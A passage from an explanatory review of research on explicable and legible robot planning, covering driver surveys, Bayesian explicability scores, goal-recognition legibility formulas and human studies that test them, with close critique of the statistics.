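| Always moves over for a parked emergency vehicle, instead of judging the traffic first | 9 | 11 |
| Waits for a four-way stop to clear, instead of crossing when its turn comes | 15 | 5 |

A modeller turned the answers with a clear majority into rules for the observer's model, apparently dropping the two questions that split 9 to 11. Writing the rules took some interpretation. For example, the majority view that a car should stay in the centre of its lane became a rule that it cannot accelerate or slow down while partway between lanes. The researchers do not mention checking such rules with the drivers.

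The four-way stop shows how easily this step can go wrong. In the published tally, 15 of the 20 drivers wanted the car to wait until the junction was clear, but Kulkarni and colleagues write that the answers favoured crossing in turn, and they built that rule into the model. Either the tally reverses the two options, or the rule is based on the preference of five drivers. The discrepancy matters because the researchers use a car that waits on its turn as one of their two illustrations of confusing behaviour.

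Most of the survey questions were also about what the car *should* do, and the researchers describe the survey as a way to elicit preferences, so the resulting model partly reflects the driving people approve of, not only the driving they expect.

### How good the fit was

Kulkarni and colleagues compared several kinds of regression by R², the share of the variation in people's scores that the predictions account for. Ordinary linear regression reached 0.50. Ridge regression, which keeps the weights on the three distances small, reached 0.54, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.90. The typical error fell from about 0.14 with ridge regression to 0.04 with the forest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

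The researchers do not say whether they measured the fit on unseen plans, which matters because a random forest is flexible enough to memorise its training data. They may have held some samples back, because ridge regression beat ordinary linear regression. With the same inputs, that could not happen on the data used for fitting, where ordinary linear regression has the smallest squared error of any weighted sum of the distances. But even if they held samples back, a random split of 159 samples from only 40 plans would usually leave other drivers' scores for the same plan in the training set, so the forest could do well by recognising the plan.

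The regression makes a single prediction for each plan, so it cannot account for disagreement between the drivers who scored it. If each sample was one driver's score, an R² of 0.90 would also suggest that disagreement over the same plan made up no more than about a tenth of the variation. Such close agreement would be surprising, since the drivers split 15 to 5 on some of the rules. Kulkarni and colleagues report no measure of agreement that would confirm it.

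The better evidence comes from a test on 13 planning problems with 10 people. On every problem, they scored the explicable plan higher than the plan chosen only for low cost. If neither planner had an advantage, this would happen about once in 8,000 times. On six of the problems, the car could have followed the explicable plan without any increase in plan cost.

This shows that the whole procedure finds plans in which people object to fewer actions, but not which parts of the procedure are responsible. The researchers did not include a planner that only minimised the total of the three distances, without learning from anyone's scores. They present the predicted scores and the participants' scores separately and do not report how well they match. The method is supposed to work because its expected plans resemble the ones people have in mind. The study did not test this, since the researchers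 did not ask participants to describe the plan they expected before showing them what the car did.

### A cup and an electronic device on one tray

The second study used a physical robot that delivers parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. Taking a cup and a device together saves a trip, but the cup may tip over and spill on the device. With no survey this time, an expert supplied the observer's model, based on what people usually expect of similar robots, and gave risky actions such as carrying the two items together a higher cost.

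Two people labelled each training plan, which gave 40 samples from 13 problems. The random forest had an accuracy of 75%, which is apparently an R² value again. Nine people then judged plans for eight new problems from pictures of the robot's progress. They gave higher scores to the plans with separate trips, all of which were less efficient than the optimal plans, and the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices.

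Those low scores may reflect disapproval instead of confusion, as objections to the broken light bulbs might. If so, the regression learns to predict disapproval, which is then counted as a lack of explicability. The expert's model would have the same problem, since it discourages risky actions whether or not they confuse anyone.

Neither robot needs to question anybody once the regression is in place, but both studies relied on people at three earlier points:

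| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's model | survey of 20 drivers, interpreted by a modeller | an expert's judgement |
| Fitting the score | 159 samples from the same 20 drivers | 40 samples, two people per plan |
| Testing the plans | 10 people, 13 problems | 9 people, 8 problems |
| Operating the robot | nobody | nobody |

Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that some settings need less of this work. In homes and factories, accepted ways of doing a task can supply the observer's model. A person and a rescue robot may start with the same model, with differences arising only as the robot's sensors collect more information. A designer could also skip the fitting stage by using the difference in cost between the two plans as the distance. This requires knowing the exact costs the observer has in mind and assumes the observer cares about nothing else.

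### One model for people who disagree

A majority vote can produce a set of expectations that almost no individual holds. In the car survey, six questions had a clear majority, and drivers gave 19 minority answers to them in total. If those answers came from 19 different drivers, only one of the 20 agreed with the majority every time. If they came from as few drivers as possible, 15 did. If the answers to different questions were unrelated, about seven would have. The published totals do not show which case is closest to the truth, so the car may be trying to meet expectations shared by most of the drivers or held by just one.

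Voting also discards the size of the majority. The model treats the rule about signalling, which all the drivers supported, the same as a rule that a quarter of them rejected. Where opinion is closely divided, the model has no rule. Eleven drivers wanted the car to judge the traffic before moving over for an emergency vehicle and nine wanted it to move over regardless, so either behaviour would go against what about half of them wanted. The distances don't reflect this disagreement, because they compare the car's plan with those of a single imaginary observer.

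An expert's guess has the same drawback, but it is harder to detect. The survey showed that drivers split 9 to 11, while the delivery study gives no way to tell whether people disagree about what a robot should put on its tray.

Averaging the scores at the fitting stage loses still more information. A plan gets 0.5 whether everyone objects to half of its actions or half the people object to all of them and the rest object to none. A designer would probably want to treat these cases differently, since a better plan would fix the first, while the second may need a different plan for each person.

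The car study collected enough data to measure how much this matters, since each driver answered all eight questions and scored seven or eight plans. The researchers could have built a separate model for each driver and checked whether it predicted that driver's scores better than the majority's model did.

### Replacing the single model

Hanni and Zhang addressed part of the problem in their work on changing beliefs, which included the taxi study. They list the features of the robot that an observer might misunderstand and build a model for every combination, so four features give 16 models. The score is then

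explicability = sum over all models of (probability of the plan under the model × belief in the model)

In one set of simulations, the 16 models start out equally likely. In the taxi study, the researchers instead asked participants about the traffic before revealing the schedule, and used their answers as the starting beliefs.

These beliefs represent one observer's uncertainty, but the same sum could represent a population. If 75% of people hold one model and 25% hold another, the models get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the minority's model still counts. However, the total doesn't show which people are confused. A plan that is certain under the first model and impossible under the second scores 0.75, the same as a plan with a probability of 0.75 under both.

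The taxi study also suggests that the plan with the best score may not be the easiest to follow. Participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, and the schedule with the second-highest explicability did better than the one with the highest. Hanni and Zhang found this "somewhat surprising". The evidence for the difference was weak (p = 0.064), and they counted it as significant only because they had set the threshold at 0.10.

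Gong and Zhang, in *Explicable Policy Search*, dispense with the hand-built model. They show a person two examples of a robot's behaviour and ask which is more expected. From many such answers, the software learns a function that gives points to each action in each situation. If the two examples have point totals of u and v, the probability that the person picks the first is

eᵘ ÷ (eᵘ + eᵛ)

so a lead of one point corresponds to a probability of about 73%. The learned function combines what the person believes about how the robot moves with what they think it is trying to do. Nobody has to write down either belief, but the function also cannot identify which of them is mistaken.

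They ask people what they expect, which suits this purpose better than asking what the car should do, as the survey of drivers did. The method can also learn from one person at a time. Gong and Zhang envisage a car that adapts to its owner, which would avoid combining the expectations of people who disagree, but each owner would first have to make a series of comparisons. They tested the method with simulated observers on navigation tasks and with people in a driving study, using situations designed to bring out mistaken beliefs about how the vehicle moves. They report that the method produced safe behaviour and that people preferred this behaviour to that produced by the other methods tested.

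A function learned from people's mistaken beliefs can reward dangerous behaviour if people expect that behaviour. *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) therefore takes the learned expectations as given and adds limits on risk while the robot is learning and afterwards.

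## Scoring a plan by whether the observer can explain it at all

A distance score compares the robot's plan with one set of expectations, while Hanni and Zhang spread the observer's belief over several. People who see a robot behave oddly can also conclude that none of their ideas about it is right. The floor manager who thinks the office robot is delivering either coffee or mail may suspect that it has broken down or is on an errand nobody mentioned.

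*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) bases a score on that suspicion. The observer starts with one or more known models of the robot, plus an "unknown" model that stands for everything the observer hasn't thought of. Each model has a prior, which is the probability the observer gives it before the robot moves, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the robot's behaviour if that model is correct. The unknown model makes every possible behaviour equally likely and normally has a lower prior than the known ones.

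Explicability is the probability left on the known models after the observer has watched the robot:

explicability = K ÷ (K + U)

Here K is the sum of prior × likelihood over the known models, and U is prior × likelihood for the unknown model. The unknown model serves a similar purpose to the blank label in Zhang and colleagues' method, but software calculates how confused the observer should be, so nobody has to report it.

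Suppose the robot could behave in 20 ways, so the unknown model gives each a likelihood of 0.05. The one known model has a prior of 0.9, and the unknown model has the remaining 0.1. If the known model gives the robot's behaviour a likelihood of 0.02, then K is 0.018, U is 0.005 and explicability is 0.018/0.023, or 0.78. Explicability is above one half, even though the behaviour fits random movement better than it fits the known model, because the observer was already confident in the known model.

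Now suppose that many better plans compete with this one in the observer's model, and its likelihood is only 0.005. Explicability falls to 0.0045/0.0095, or 0.47, although the plan is as far from the expected plan as before. The plans' likelihoods must add up to 1, so each good alternative lowers the likelihood of the others. If one efficient plan had almost all the likelihood and three others became equally efficient, the likelihood of every remaining plan would drop to about a quarter of its previous value. Sreedharan and colleagues think this matches intuition, because the robot has passed over more options the observer would have considered better.

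The result also depends heavily on the prior someone chooses for the unknown model. If that prior were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the second plan would score 0.91 instead of 0.47.

### Recovering the distance score

The distance-based score is a special case of this one. It requires an observer who has a single known model and has seen the whole plan, together with a rule that turns costs into likelihoods. A common rule treats the robot as "noisily rational", meaning that it usually picks cheap plans but not always:

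likelihood is proportional to e^(−β × extra cost)

The extra cost is the difference between the plan's cost and that of the lowest-cost plan, both in the observer's model. β sets how strongly the observer expects low-cost plans. When β is 1, each extra unit of cost divides the likelihood by about 2.7. A plan closer in cost to the optimal one therefore has a higher likelihood and a higher explicability, so the two scores rank the plans in the same order. A very large β gives an all-or-nothing score in which only optimal plans are explicable. A β of 0 makes all plans equally likely, which makes the known model identical to the unknown one.

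The match is only in how plans are ordered. Doubling the likelihood in the first example, from 0.02 to 0.04, raises explicability only from 0.78 to 0.88. The order also holds only among plans for the same problem, since another problem may have more or fewer good alternatives. Sreedharan and colleagues note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that the derivation covers only distances measured as a difference in cost from an optimal plan. The score that Kulkarni and colleagues fitted to drivers' judgements compares actions, causal links and states, so it would need its own likelihood rule.

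When there are several known models, explicability is their combined probability, regardless of whether one of them explains the behaviour or all of them do. Legibility, in this account, is the part of that total that comes from models with the robot's true goal, so it can never be higher than explicability. This means that a plan the observer can't explain can't reveal the robot's goal either.

### More good routes, a little more surprise

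Sreedharan and colleagues tested three predictions on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first was that good alternatives make a plan more surprising. Each participant saw two nearly identical maps side by side, one with more possible routes to the goal, and rated the robot's plan on each from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The survey had two versions, with the maps' positions swapped between them.

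The researchers also asked participants to describe the plan they would have expected, and kept only the 22 of 34 who described a straight line. Their average surprise was 8.227 on the map with more routes and 7.591 on the other (p = 0.0401). The difference is in the predicted direction but imprecise, with a 95% interval, calculated from the p-value, of just above zero to about 1.2 points.

The exclusions were reasonable because the prediction concerns people who expect the same plan, but they make the result fragile. The differences among the 22 people included add up to 14 points, so the 12 people excluded would have cancelled the effect if they had leaned the other way by an average of 1.2 points. The exclusions also show a practical problem with the score, because a robot in an office cannot screen the people watching it. About a third of the participants did not describe the expectation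 the researchers had assumed, either through carelessness or because they expected something else.

This prediction is less certain than it looks because the new routes are also possible behaviours for the unknown model. If the number of possible behaviours rose from 20 to 80, that model's likelihood for each would fall from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the plan that scored 0.47 would return to 0.78. Explicability falls only if the better plans reduce the known model's likelihood by a larger factor than the extra routes reduce the unknown model's. The researchers report no calculated scores for these two maps, so it is hard to tell how large a difference the theory predicts. They also moved the start and the goal sideways between the maps, which may have had its own effect.

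### One goal or two

The second prediction was that a plan is equally unsurprising whether it fits one known goal or two. The instructions said that the robot might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something the participant didn't know about. One group saw the beginning of a route that could lead to either object, and another group saw one that could lead only to the coffee. The calculated explicability was almost the same, at 0.9912 for two goals and 0.9903 for one. (The priors behind these figures are 0.445 for each goal and 0.01 for the unknown model, which add up to only 0.9. Raising the first two to 0.495 barely changes the scores.)

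Participants rated their surprise on a seven-point scale and said what they thought the robot was doing. The researchers kept only the people who gave the intended answer, which was both goals in the first group (32 of 34) and only coffee in the second (31 of 35). Their average surprise was 2.218 for two goals and 1.867 for one (p = 0.4).

Sreedharan and colleagues read this as support for their prediction, calling 0.4 a high probability for the null hypothesis that there is no difference. A p-value of 0.4 means instead that if there were no real difference, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about 40% of the time. A small study can easily miss a real difference, and here the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly half a point in one direction to 1.2 points in the other. To show that two plans are equally surprising, researchers have to decide beforehand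 what difference would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

The difference that counted as an effect in the first study was 6.4% of its scale's range, and the difference that counted as equality in the second was nearly as large, at 5.9%. The first study could detect smaller differences than the second because each person rated both maps. The second also had little room for differences because both averages were near the bottom of its scale.

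Its filter raises a different problem from the first study's, because people who misread the route are part of the result in a study of how people interpret plans. Only six of the 69 participants gave an unintended answer, so excluding them may not have changed the averages much, but they could well have been among the more surprised.

### The detour that rules out the mail

The third prediction concerns a weakness in standard legibility scores, which assume the observer is certain that the robot has one of the listed goals. If the robot does something that makes the mail unreachable, this observer must conclude that its goal is the coffee, however absurd the route. Suppose the route has a likelihood of 0.0001 if the goal is coffee and 0 if it is mail. A standard score then gives coffee a probability of 1. But if the unknown model has a prior of just 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.05, and the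 two goals share the remaining prior equally, the probability of coffee is only about 0.09 and that of "something else" is about 0.91.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested which conclusion people draw by showing each participant the beginning of one route and asking for the robot's goal. The robot could not move backwards or revisit a cell, so it could not reach the mail once it had gone far enough to the right. They told participants that the robot might have other tasks. The maps also showed a plant and a trash bin, one in the direction of each route, but the instructions did not mention either object.

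| | Detour | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Responses collected | 34 | 34 |
| Responses kept | 30 | 31 |
| Most common answer | neither coffee nor mail (27) | coffee, the true goal (28) |

This time the researchers filtered participants by asking about a rule of the game, whether the robot could revisit cells. They also removed two responses that they believed came from one person. These exclusions cannot explain the result. Even if all four people missing from the detour group had answered "coffee", 27 of 34 would still have said "neither". If all three people missing from the other group had been wrong, 28 of 34 would still have been right.

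This is the strongest of the three findings. Under a standard score, the detour is conclusive evidence for coffee, but at most three of the 30 people drew that conclusion. The extra objects and the mention of other tasks did not cause this on their own, because people who saw the ordinary route had them too and still identified the goal.

It is less clear that the detour was inexplicable. Someone who saw the robot heading towards the bin may have decided that it was going to empty it, a reasonable but wrong explanation. Someone else may have thought the robot was faulty. Both would answer "neither", and in the theory both shift their belief to the unknown model, which means only "not what I thought". The researchers report no surprise ratings for these routes that could separate the two reactions. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that a longer interaction would require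 working out the observer's new hypothesis. They also point out that people may be more tolerant of detours when they know a robot is trying to signal its goal, but the participants had no reason to think this robot was doing that.

Later researchers have used the unknown model to limit such detours. According to Persiani and Hellström, earlier work had found that a planner can make a plan arbitrarily legible by making it less efficient, so it has to balance legibility against efficiency. The unknown model adds a second reason to limit detours, because an exaggerated signal confuses the observer. Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, penalise a simulated robot for seeming random. The robot swings away from both possible destinations to show which one is its goal when legibility is its only aim, but it makes a smaller detour when the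 penalty is added.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) applies the same penalty where the observer can see only part of the robot's route. In one of its mazes, the observer sees only one row of cells. A robot that maximises legibility returns several times to the visible cell on its goal's side before going to the goal, because each appearance strengthens the calculated belief in that goal. A robot that minimises the probability of seeming random goes straight to a visible cell that suits all three possible goals, then finishes as quickly as it can.

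The repeated appearances illustrate what can go wrong when the calculated observer never gets suspicious. But these results come from simulations, where the same assumptions both produce and score the behaviour. Miura and Zilberstein leave tests with people to future work. The three studies from 2020 don't fill that gap, because they tested only which way a difference went or whether it was absent. Checking the score itself would mean calculating it for many plans and comparing the numbers with people's judgements of the same plans.

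### Being surprised and being able to explain

The first two studies used surprise as the criterion for explicability. This is a natural choice because the score is supposed to fall as the observer runs out of explanations, but psychologists have found that surprise depends on more than probability. In an experiment in *Making Sense of Surprise*, by Maguire, Maguire and Keane, students rated how likely rain was the next day and how surprising it would be. Some descriptions said that it rained one day a week, and others that high pressure was bringing clear, sunny weather. The students thought rain was about equally unlikely in both cases (15% and 16%), but rated its surprise at 2.6 out of 7 in the first and 5.2 in the second. The Bayesian score gives two equally likely behaviours the same explicability if the priors and the unknown model are also the same.

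Maguire and colleagues also describe a study by Teigen and Keren about Erik, a runner with two laps to go. Participants gave him a 37.4% chance of winning when he was second behind a clear leader, and 14.1% when all the runners were bunched together. Yet they rated a win from second place as slightly more surprising (4.16 out of 5) than a win from the bunch (3.96). One strong favourite seems to have mattered more than many rivals. This doesn't contradict the robot study, where the alternatives were better than the route the robot took, but it is a reason not to assume that surprise simply rises with the number of alternatives.

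Maguire and colleagues asked people to rate how surprising they found unexpected events, such as an alarm clock failing to ring. Ratings averaged 5.01 among people who simply read about the events and 4.84 among those who first wrote down their own explanation, which was not a significant difference. The average was only 3.97 among people whose version of the story gave the most common of these explanations as the cause. An observer could therefore work out correctly why a robot took a detour and still rate it as surprising, because they can't be sure their explanation is right.

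Surprise ratings have other uses. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a 2025 paper on household robots, people rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation.

In that survey, each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by about 3.3. A robot that could predict surprise could therefore estimate fairly well when to explain itself.

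Low surprise is much weaker evidence of understanding. In the second robot study, people who saw the ambiguous route rated their surprise at 2.2 out of 7 on average, although everyone the researchers kept in that group had said the route could lead to either coffee or mail. They were unsurprised but didn't know what the robot was fetching. This counts as a success under the score, because the score adds up the known models regardless of which one is true.

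People can also be unsurprised because they know too little. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, argue that surprise reflects how hard an event is to explain, and they repeat an example about two friends watching American football. A player punts on third down, one play earlier than usual. The friend who knows the game is surprised, but the novice sees nothing odd until the first friend explains why the punt is unusual.

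The Bayesian score has the same flaw. If an observer has no particular expectations of the robot, β is 0 and the known model gives every behaviour the same likelihood as the unknown model. Watching the robot then doesn't change the probability of either model, so with the priors from the first example every plan has an explicability of 0.9, higher than the 0.78 from the observer who had definite expectations. Unlike a surprise rating, a question about the robot's goal, such as the one in the third study, can distinguish a novice from someone who has understood the plan.

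## Calculating how clearly a plan reveals its goal, and checking against people's guesses

A question about a robot's goal has a right answer, which makes legibility easier to test than explicability. Researchers can stop a video partway through, ask viewers what the robot is going for and count the correct guesses. They can also calculate legibility without viewers, using a kind of inference called goal recognition. A program takes the observer's place and calculates the probability of each possible goal, given the robot's actions so far. The score is the probability of the true goal. This method needs no human answers because the true goal is already known, but it requires assumptions about how people reason.

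### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, meaning at a low cost, such as a short distance. Their simulated observer gives each goal a probability proportional to

prior probability of the goal × e^(−extra cost)

The extra cost is the cost of the movement so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the current position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. This applies the "noisily rational" rule from the Bayesian explicability score to an unfinished movement.

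Suppose a robot's hand starts 10 units from both a green bottle and a red one. It moves 4 units straight towards the green bottle and is then 6 units from the green bottle and 7 from the red. If cost is distance, the extra cost is 4 + 6 − 10 = 0 for green and 4 + 7 − 10 = 1 for red. With equal priors, the probability of green is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73.

If the hand had wandered for 8 units before reaching the same point, both extra costs would be 4 higher and the probability would still be 0.73. Wasted movement cancels out because it counts equally against every goal on the list. A score like this can therefore reward a detour that makes people doubt the robot is pursuing any of those goals.

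To score a complete movement, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time and give earlier moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | movement up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

Here T is the total duration. A rough version divides a movement into four parts with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the score is 0.66. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 have the same plain average, 0.75, but the score is 0.72 because the goal is clearer at the start.

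*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) and *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) both still use this formula. The second uses path length as the cost, while Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost based on squared speed. Scores calculated using the same formula with different costs may not be comparable.

Even the unit of length can change the probability. If each unit in the bottle example is 10 centimetres, measuring in metres reduces the extra cost for red from 1 to 0.1, and the probability of green drops to 0.52. Measuring in centimetres raises the probability of green above 0.99.

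### The same idea for plans made of separate actions

Persiani and Hellström extended the approach to task plans. For each possible goal, an ordinary planner finds the cheapest plan, and then the cheapest plan that contains the actions observed so far in the right order. To force those actions into the second plan, the software attaches a marker to each one. An action can set its marker only after the previous action has set its own, and the last marker becomes part of the goal. The two costs give a ratio:

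R = cost of the cheapest plan ÷ cost of the cheapest plan containing the observed actions

R is 1 if the observed actions are an efficient start towards the goal, and falls towards 0 as they become more of a diversion. The probability of each goal is then proportional to

prior probability of the goal × e^(R/τ)

where τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the observer reacts to inefficiency. The closer these probabilities come to certainty about the true goal, the more legible the plan is. In their tests, Persiani and Hellström averaged the result over all the steps with equal weight.

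The robot can make this calculation from the observer's point of view. In one example, a scout robot searches a building while a commander follows it on a map that doesn't show the obstacles. The robot calculates legibility on the commander's map and takes a less efficient route, over some of the obstacles, because it shows more clearly which room the robot is heading for. Persiani and Hellström stress that the commander doesn't have to label anything or describe what they believe. But the robot has to guess what the commander believes, and here it guesses that they imagine an empty floor.

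Persiani and Hellström tested the method on nine standard planning domains, with four possible goals for each problem. With no penalty for inefficiency, the most legible of 200 candidate plans scored 1.54 times as high for legibility as the most efficient plan on average, but was 2.09 times as long. In a block-stacking domain, it was about six times as long. With the heaviest penalty, the plans were no longer than the most efficient ones, but scored only 1.01 times as high. The simulated observer both selected and scored these plans, so the tests show the trade-off between legibility and efficiency under the model, but not whether people find the plans clearer. They leave that question to future work.

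### How sure the simulated observer is

Suppose two goals are equally likely and the lowest-cost plan for each has a cost of 10. The robot's first actions belong to a lowest-cost plan for its true goal, so the ratio for that goal is 10/10, or 1. The lowest-cost plan for the other goal that includes these actions has a cost of 15, so its ratio is 10/15, or 0.667. The true goal has a probability of 0.58 at a temperature of 1 and 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1, so the same actions can give very different results depending on the assumption about people.

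A temperature of 1 also makes a high score impossible, because the ratios must lie between 0 and 1. With two equally likely goals, the probability of the true one can't exceed 0.73, however clear the plan is. With four, the limit is 0.48.

A robot that only compares plans might seem to avoid this problem, since it needs to know which plan is clearer and not by how much. But the temperature can also change the order. In this example, the "lead" is the true goal's ratio minus the other goal's ratio, and the score is the average probability of the true goal over two steps:

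| | Lead after step 1 | Lead after step 2 | Score at temperature 1 | Score at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Plan B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

At the higher temperature, the robot would choose plan B, which reveals nothing at first but later gives a strong clue. At the lower temperature, it would choose plan A, because even a weak clue is enough to convince the simulated observer.

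Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, interpret the temperature as inattention. A pedestrian who is texting has a high temperature and remains unsure what the robot intends, while an attentive one quickly settles on the goal that best fits the robot's movement. This gives the temperature a psychological meaning, but its value for real pedestrians still has to be determined. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula has no separate temperature, so the scale of the cost has the same effect, which is why the unit of length mattered in the bottle example.

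### Checking one score against people

Dragan and Srinivasa tested their legibility score by showing people slowed-down videos of a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching towards one of two nearby objects. Viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. A correct answer earned more points the earlier it came, and a wrong answer earned none. Viewers averaged 6.75 points on reaches with the higher calculated legibility and 5.73 on the others (p = 0.019), compared with 2.5 for guessing at random times. However, this difference in legibility accounted for only about 2% of the variation in points.

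They attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer. When they asked five people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object if it reached straight ahead. A simulation that assumes people expect a direct reach would misjudge how this person interprets a wide one.

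Dragan and Srinivasa ran a second experiment to test whether people's guesses keep improving as the calculated score rises. They made seven versions of a dot's path, from a straight line to an extreme curve, and collected 297 usable responses. A moderate curve helped people considerably, but more extreme curves brought no further improvement. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme curve were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither target. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a planner should rely on the score only for movements that stay reasonably efficient.

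### Ten scores and 640 people

Most researchers have tested their own legibility score by comparing a movement it favours with a baseline. This shows whether one score can improve on one alternative. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) point out in *A new approach to evaluating legibility* that comparing ten scores this way would take 45 experiments. Instead, they made a fixed set of movements without using any of the scores, asked people to guess the goals, and compared all ten scores with the same guesses.

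They ran two studies, both with a robot arm reaching for one of several coloured objects:

| | Video study | Simulation study |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | real, on video | simulated |
| Possible targets | 3 | 4 |
| Handmade reaches | 8 | 2 |
| Share of each reach shown | 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% | 50% |
| Viewing angles | 1 | 3 |
| Clips | 32 | 6 |
| People | 640 | 102 |

In the video study, about 80 people watched each reach as four clips, from shortest to longest, and chose a target or "no answer" after each one. The share of correct answers was the human measure of that clip's legibility. People generally did better as they saw more of the reach, although one reach became harder to read at the halfway point. Another, which the researchers had designed to be confusing, misled people at first.

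Wallkotter and colleagues then calculated the ten scores for each clip. The scores came from six earlier papers and included Dragan and Srinivasa's. The researchers compared each score with the human measure using a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the clips. It is 1 if the score and people's guesses give the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

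The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in absolute value. With a correlation of that size, the score will correctly identify which of two randomly chosen clips people read better about two times out of three, compared with half the time for a coin toss. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only eight reaches, so small differences between the scores mean little.

A score by Busch and colleagues correlated most strongly with people's guesses, but it is itself calculated from whether a person identified the goal correctly and how long they took. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a calculation can replace human guesses. Wallkotter and colleagues note that the score takes at least as many resources as asking people directly. Among the scores that don't use guesses, they recommend one by Bodden and colleagues that uses the angle between the hand's direction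 of movement and the direction of the target.

### Why some scores had the wrong sign

The scores designed as rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trying to earn points, correlated negatively with people's guesses, so they tended to be lower for clips that people found clearer. Wallkotter and colleagues traced this to a penalty for long movements, which the designers had included to stop robots from wasting time. A clip that shows more of a reach makes the target easier to guess, but it also gets a larger penalty because the movement is longer. Suppose the legibility part of a score rises from 0.4 to 0.9 between the first clip and the last, while the penalty grows from 0.5 to 2. The total then falls from −0.1 to −1.1.

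The wrong sign therefore comes partly from comparing short clips with long ones. The penalty would hardly affect a robot choosing between complete reaches of similar length.

The same feature of the study may have raised the other scores' correlations with people's guesses. People did better with longer clips, so a score equal to the percentage shown would also have correlated with their guesses. The researchers did not include this comparison or report correlations for each stage separately, so it is unclear how much of the typical correlation of 0.5 comes from distinguishing clear reaches from confusing ones and how much comes from goals becoming clearer with time.

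Most of the scores were highly correlated with one another, but Dragan and Srinivasa's had only low or medium correlations with the rest, despite agreeing with people's guesses about as well. This is possible because two scores that each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's guesses can have any correlation with each other from −0.5 to 1, so they could favour quite different movements.

Wallkotter and colleagues give two reasons why the scores might be better than these results suggest. They used settings from the original papers instead of tuning them for these reaches, and some of the scores were developed for other situations. Both points are fair, but tuning a score to match people's guesses requires collecting those guesses first, so the method would still depend on human judgement.

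The choice of reaches could also have inflated the scores. One of the eight was deliberately confusing, and a set that includes extremes is usually easier to rank. A robot choosing among several sensible movements would have to make finer distinctions. Wallkotter and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how varied the reaches are, and that nobody yet knows how many reaches, or which ones, would be enough to represent a task.

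### What the observer can see

In the simulation study, people saw the first half of two reaches from one of three angles, and the angle affected how often they identified the target. Most of the ten scores don't account for the angle, so each reach had the same value from all three.

This study is much weaker as a comparison of the scores. A score that ignores the angle has at most two values for the six clips, one for each reach, so the sign of its correlation depends entirely on which reach it ranks higher. Dragan and Srinivasa's score ranked the straighter reach higher, but people found that reach harder to read, so the correlation was negative. With a different reach, it could easily have been positive.

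One of the ten scores takes the viewing angle into account. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa project the movement onto a flat image of what the observer sees and calculate the costs there. For example, a robot reaching for the farther of two bottles might swing sideways to make its target clear from above, but someone watching from the side would hardly notice the swing. From the side, the farther bottle appears higher up, so the robot can signal its target by raising its hand.

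In Nikolaidis and colleagues' test with a simulated robot arm, people identified the target 44% of the time when the calculation used their viewpoint, and 20% of the time when it assumed an observer who could see everything. This is a large improvement, but if people had only two bottles to choose from, as in the paper's illustrations, guessing would have been right half the time, and both movements would have misled more than half of them. The researchers accept that the arm's movement alone may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest also using the robot's head and torso.

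They had more success predicting the effect of hiding part of a movement. In another experiment, 94 people watched a dot pass behind a screen with a small window in it. One path went past the window and the other missed it. The model predicted that the first path would make the goal clearer while the dot was behind the screen, and that the difference would nearly disappear once the dot came out. People's confidence and success followed this pattern. This match is better evidence for the simulated observer than a single difference between two averages, because it covers several moments.

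Where people are looking can also matter. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed paths for robot waiters that place goal-revealing movements where a particular customer can see them. They studied these paths with 300 people online.

### Observers who don't expect perfect planning

Persiani and Hellström's simulated observer compares the costs of optimal plans, but people may not expect others to plan optimally. In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) investigated this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze. They recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 95. Participants first solved puzzles. They then saw the same mazes with two possible destinations for a box and judged which one another player was aiming for.

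The standard method, which compares optimal plans, fitted people's answers much worse than a simulated player that thinks only a limited number of steps ahead. The comparison put the standard method at some disadvantage, because the researchers had designed two of the three types of maze so that the moves would favour neither destination under optimal planning. The method therefore could not predict the conclusions people drew from the moves in those mazes.

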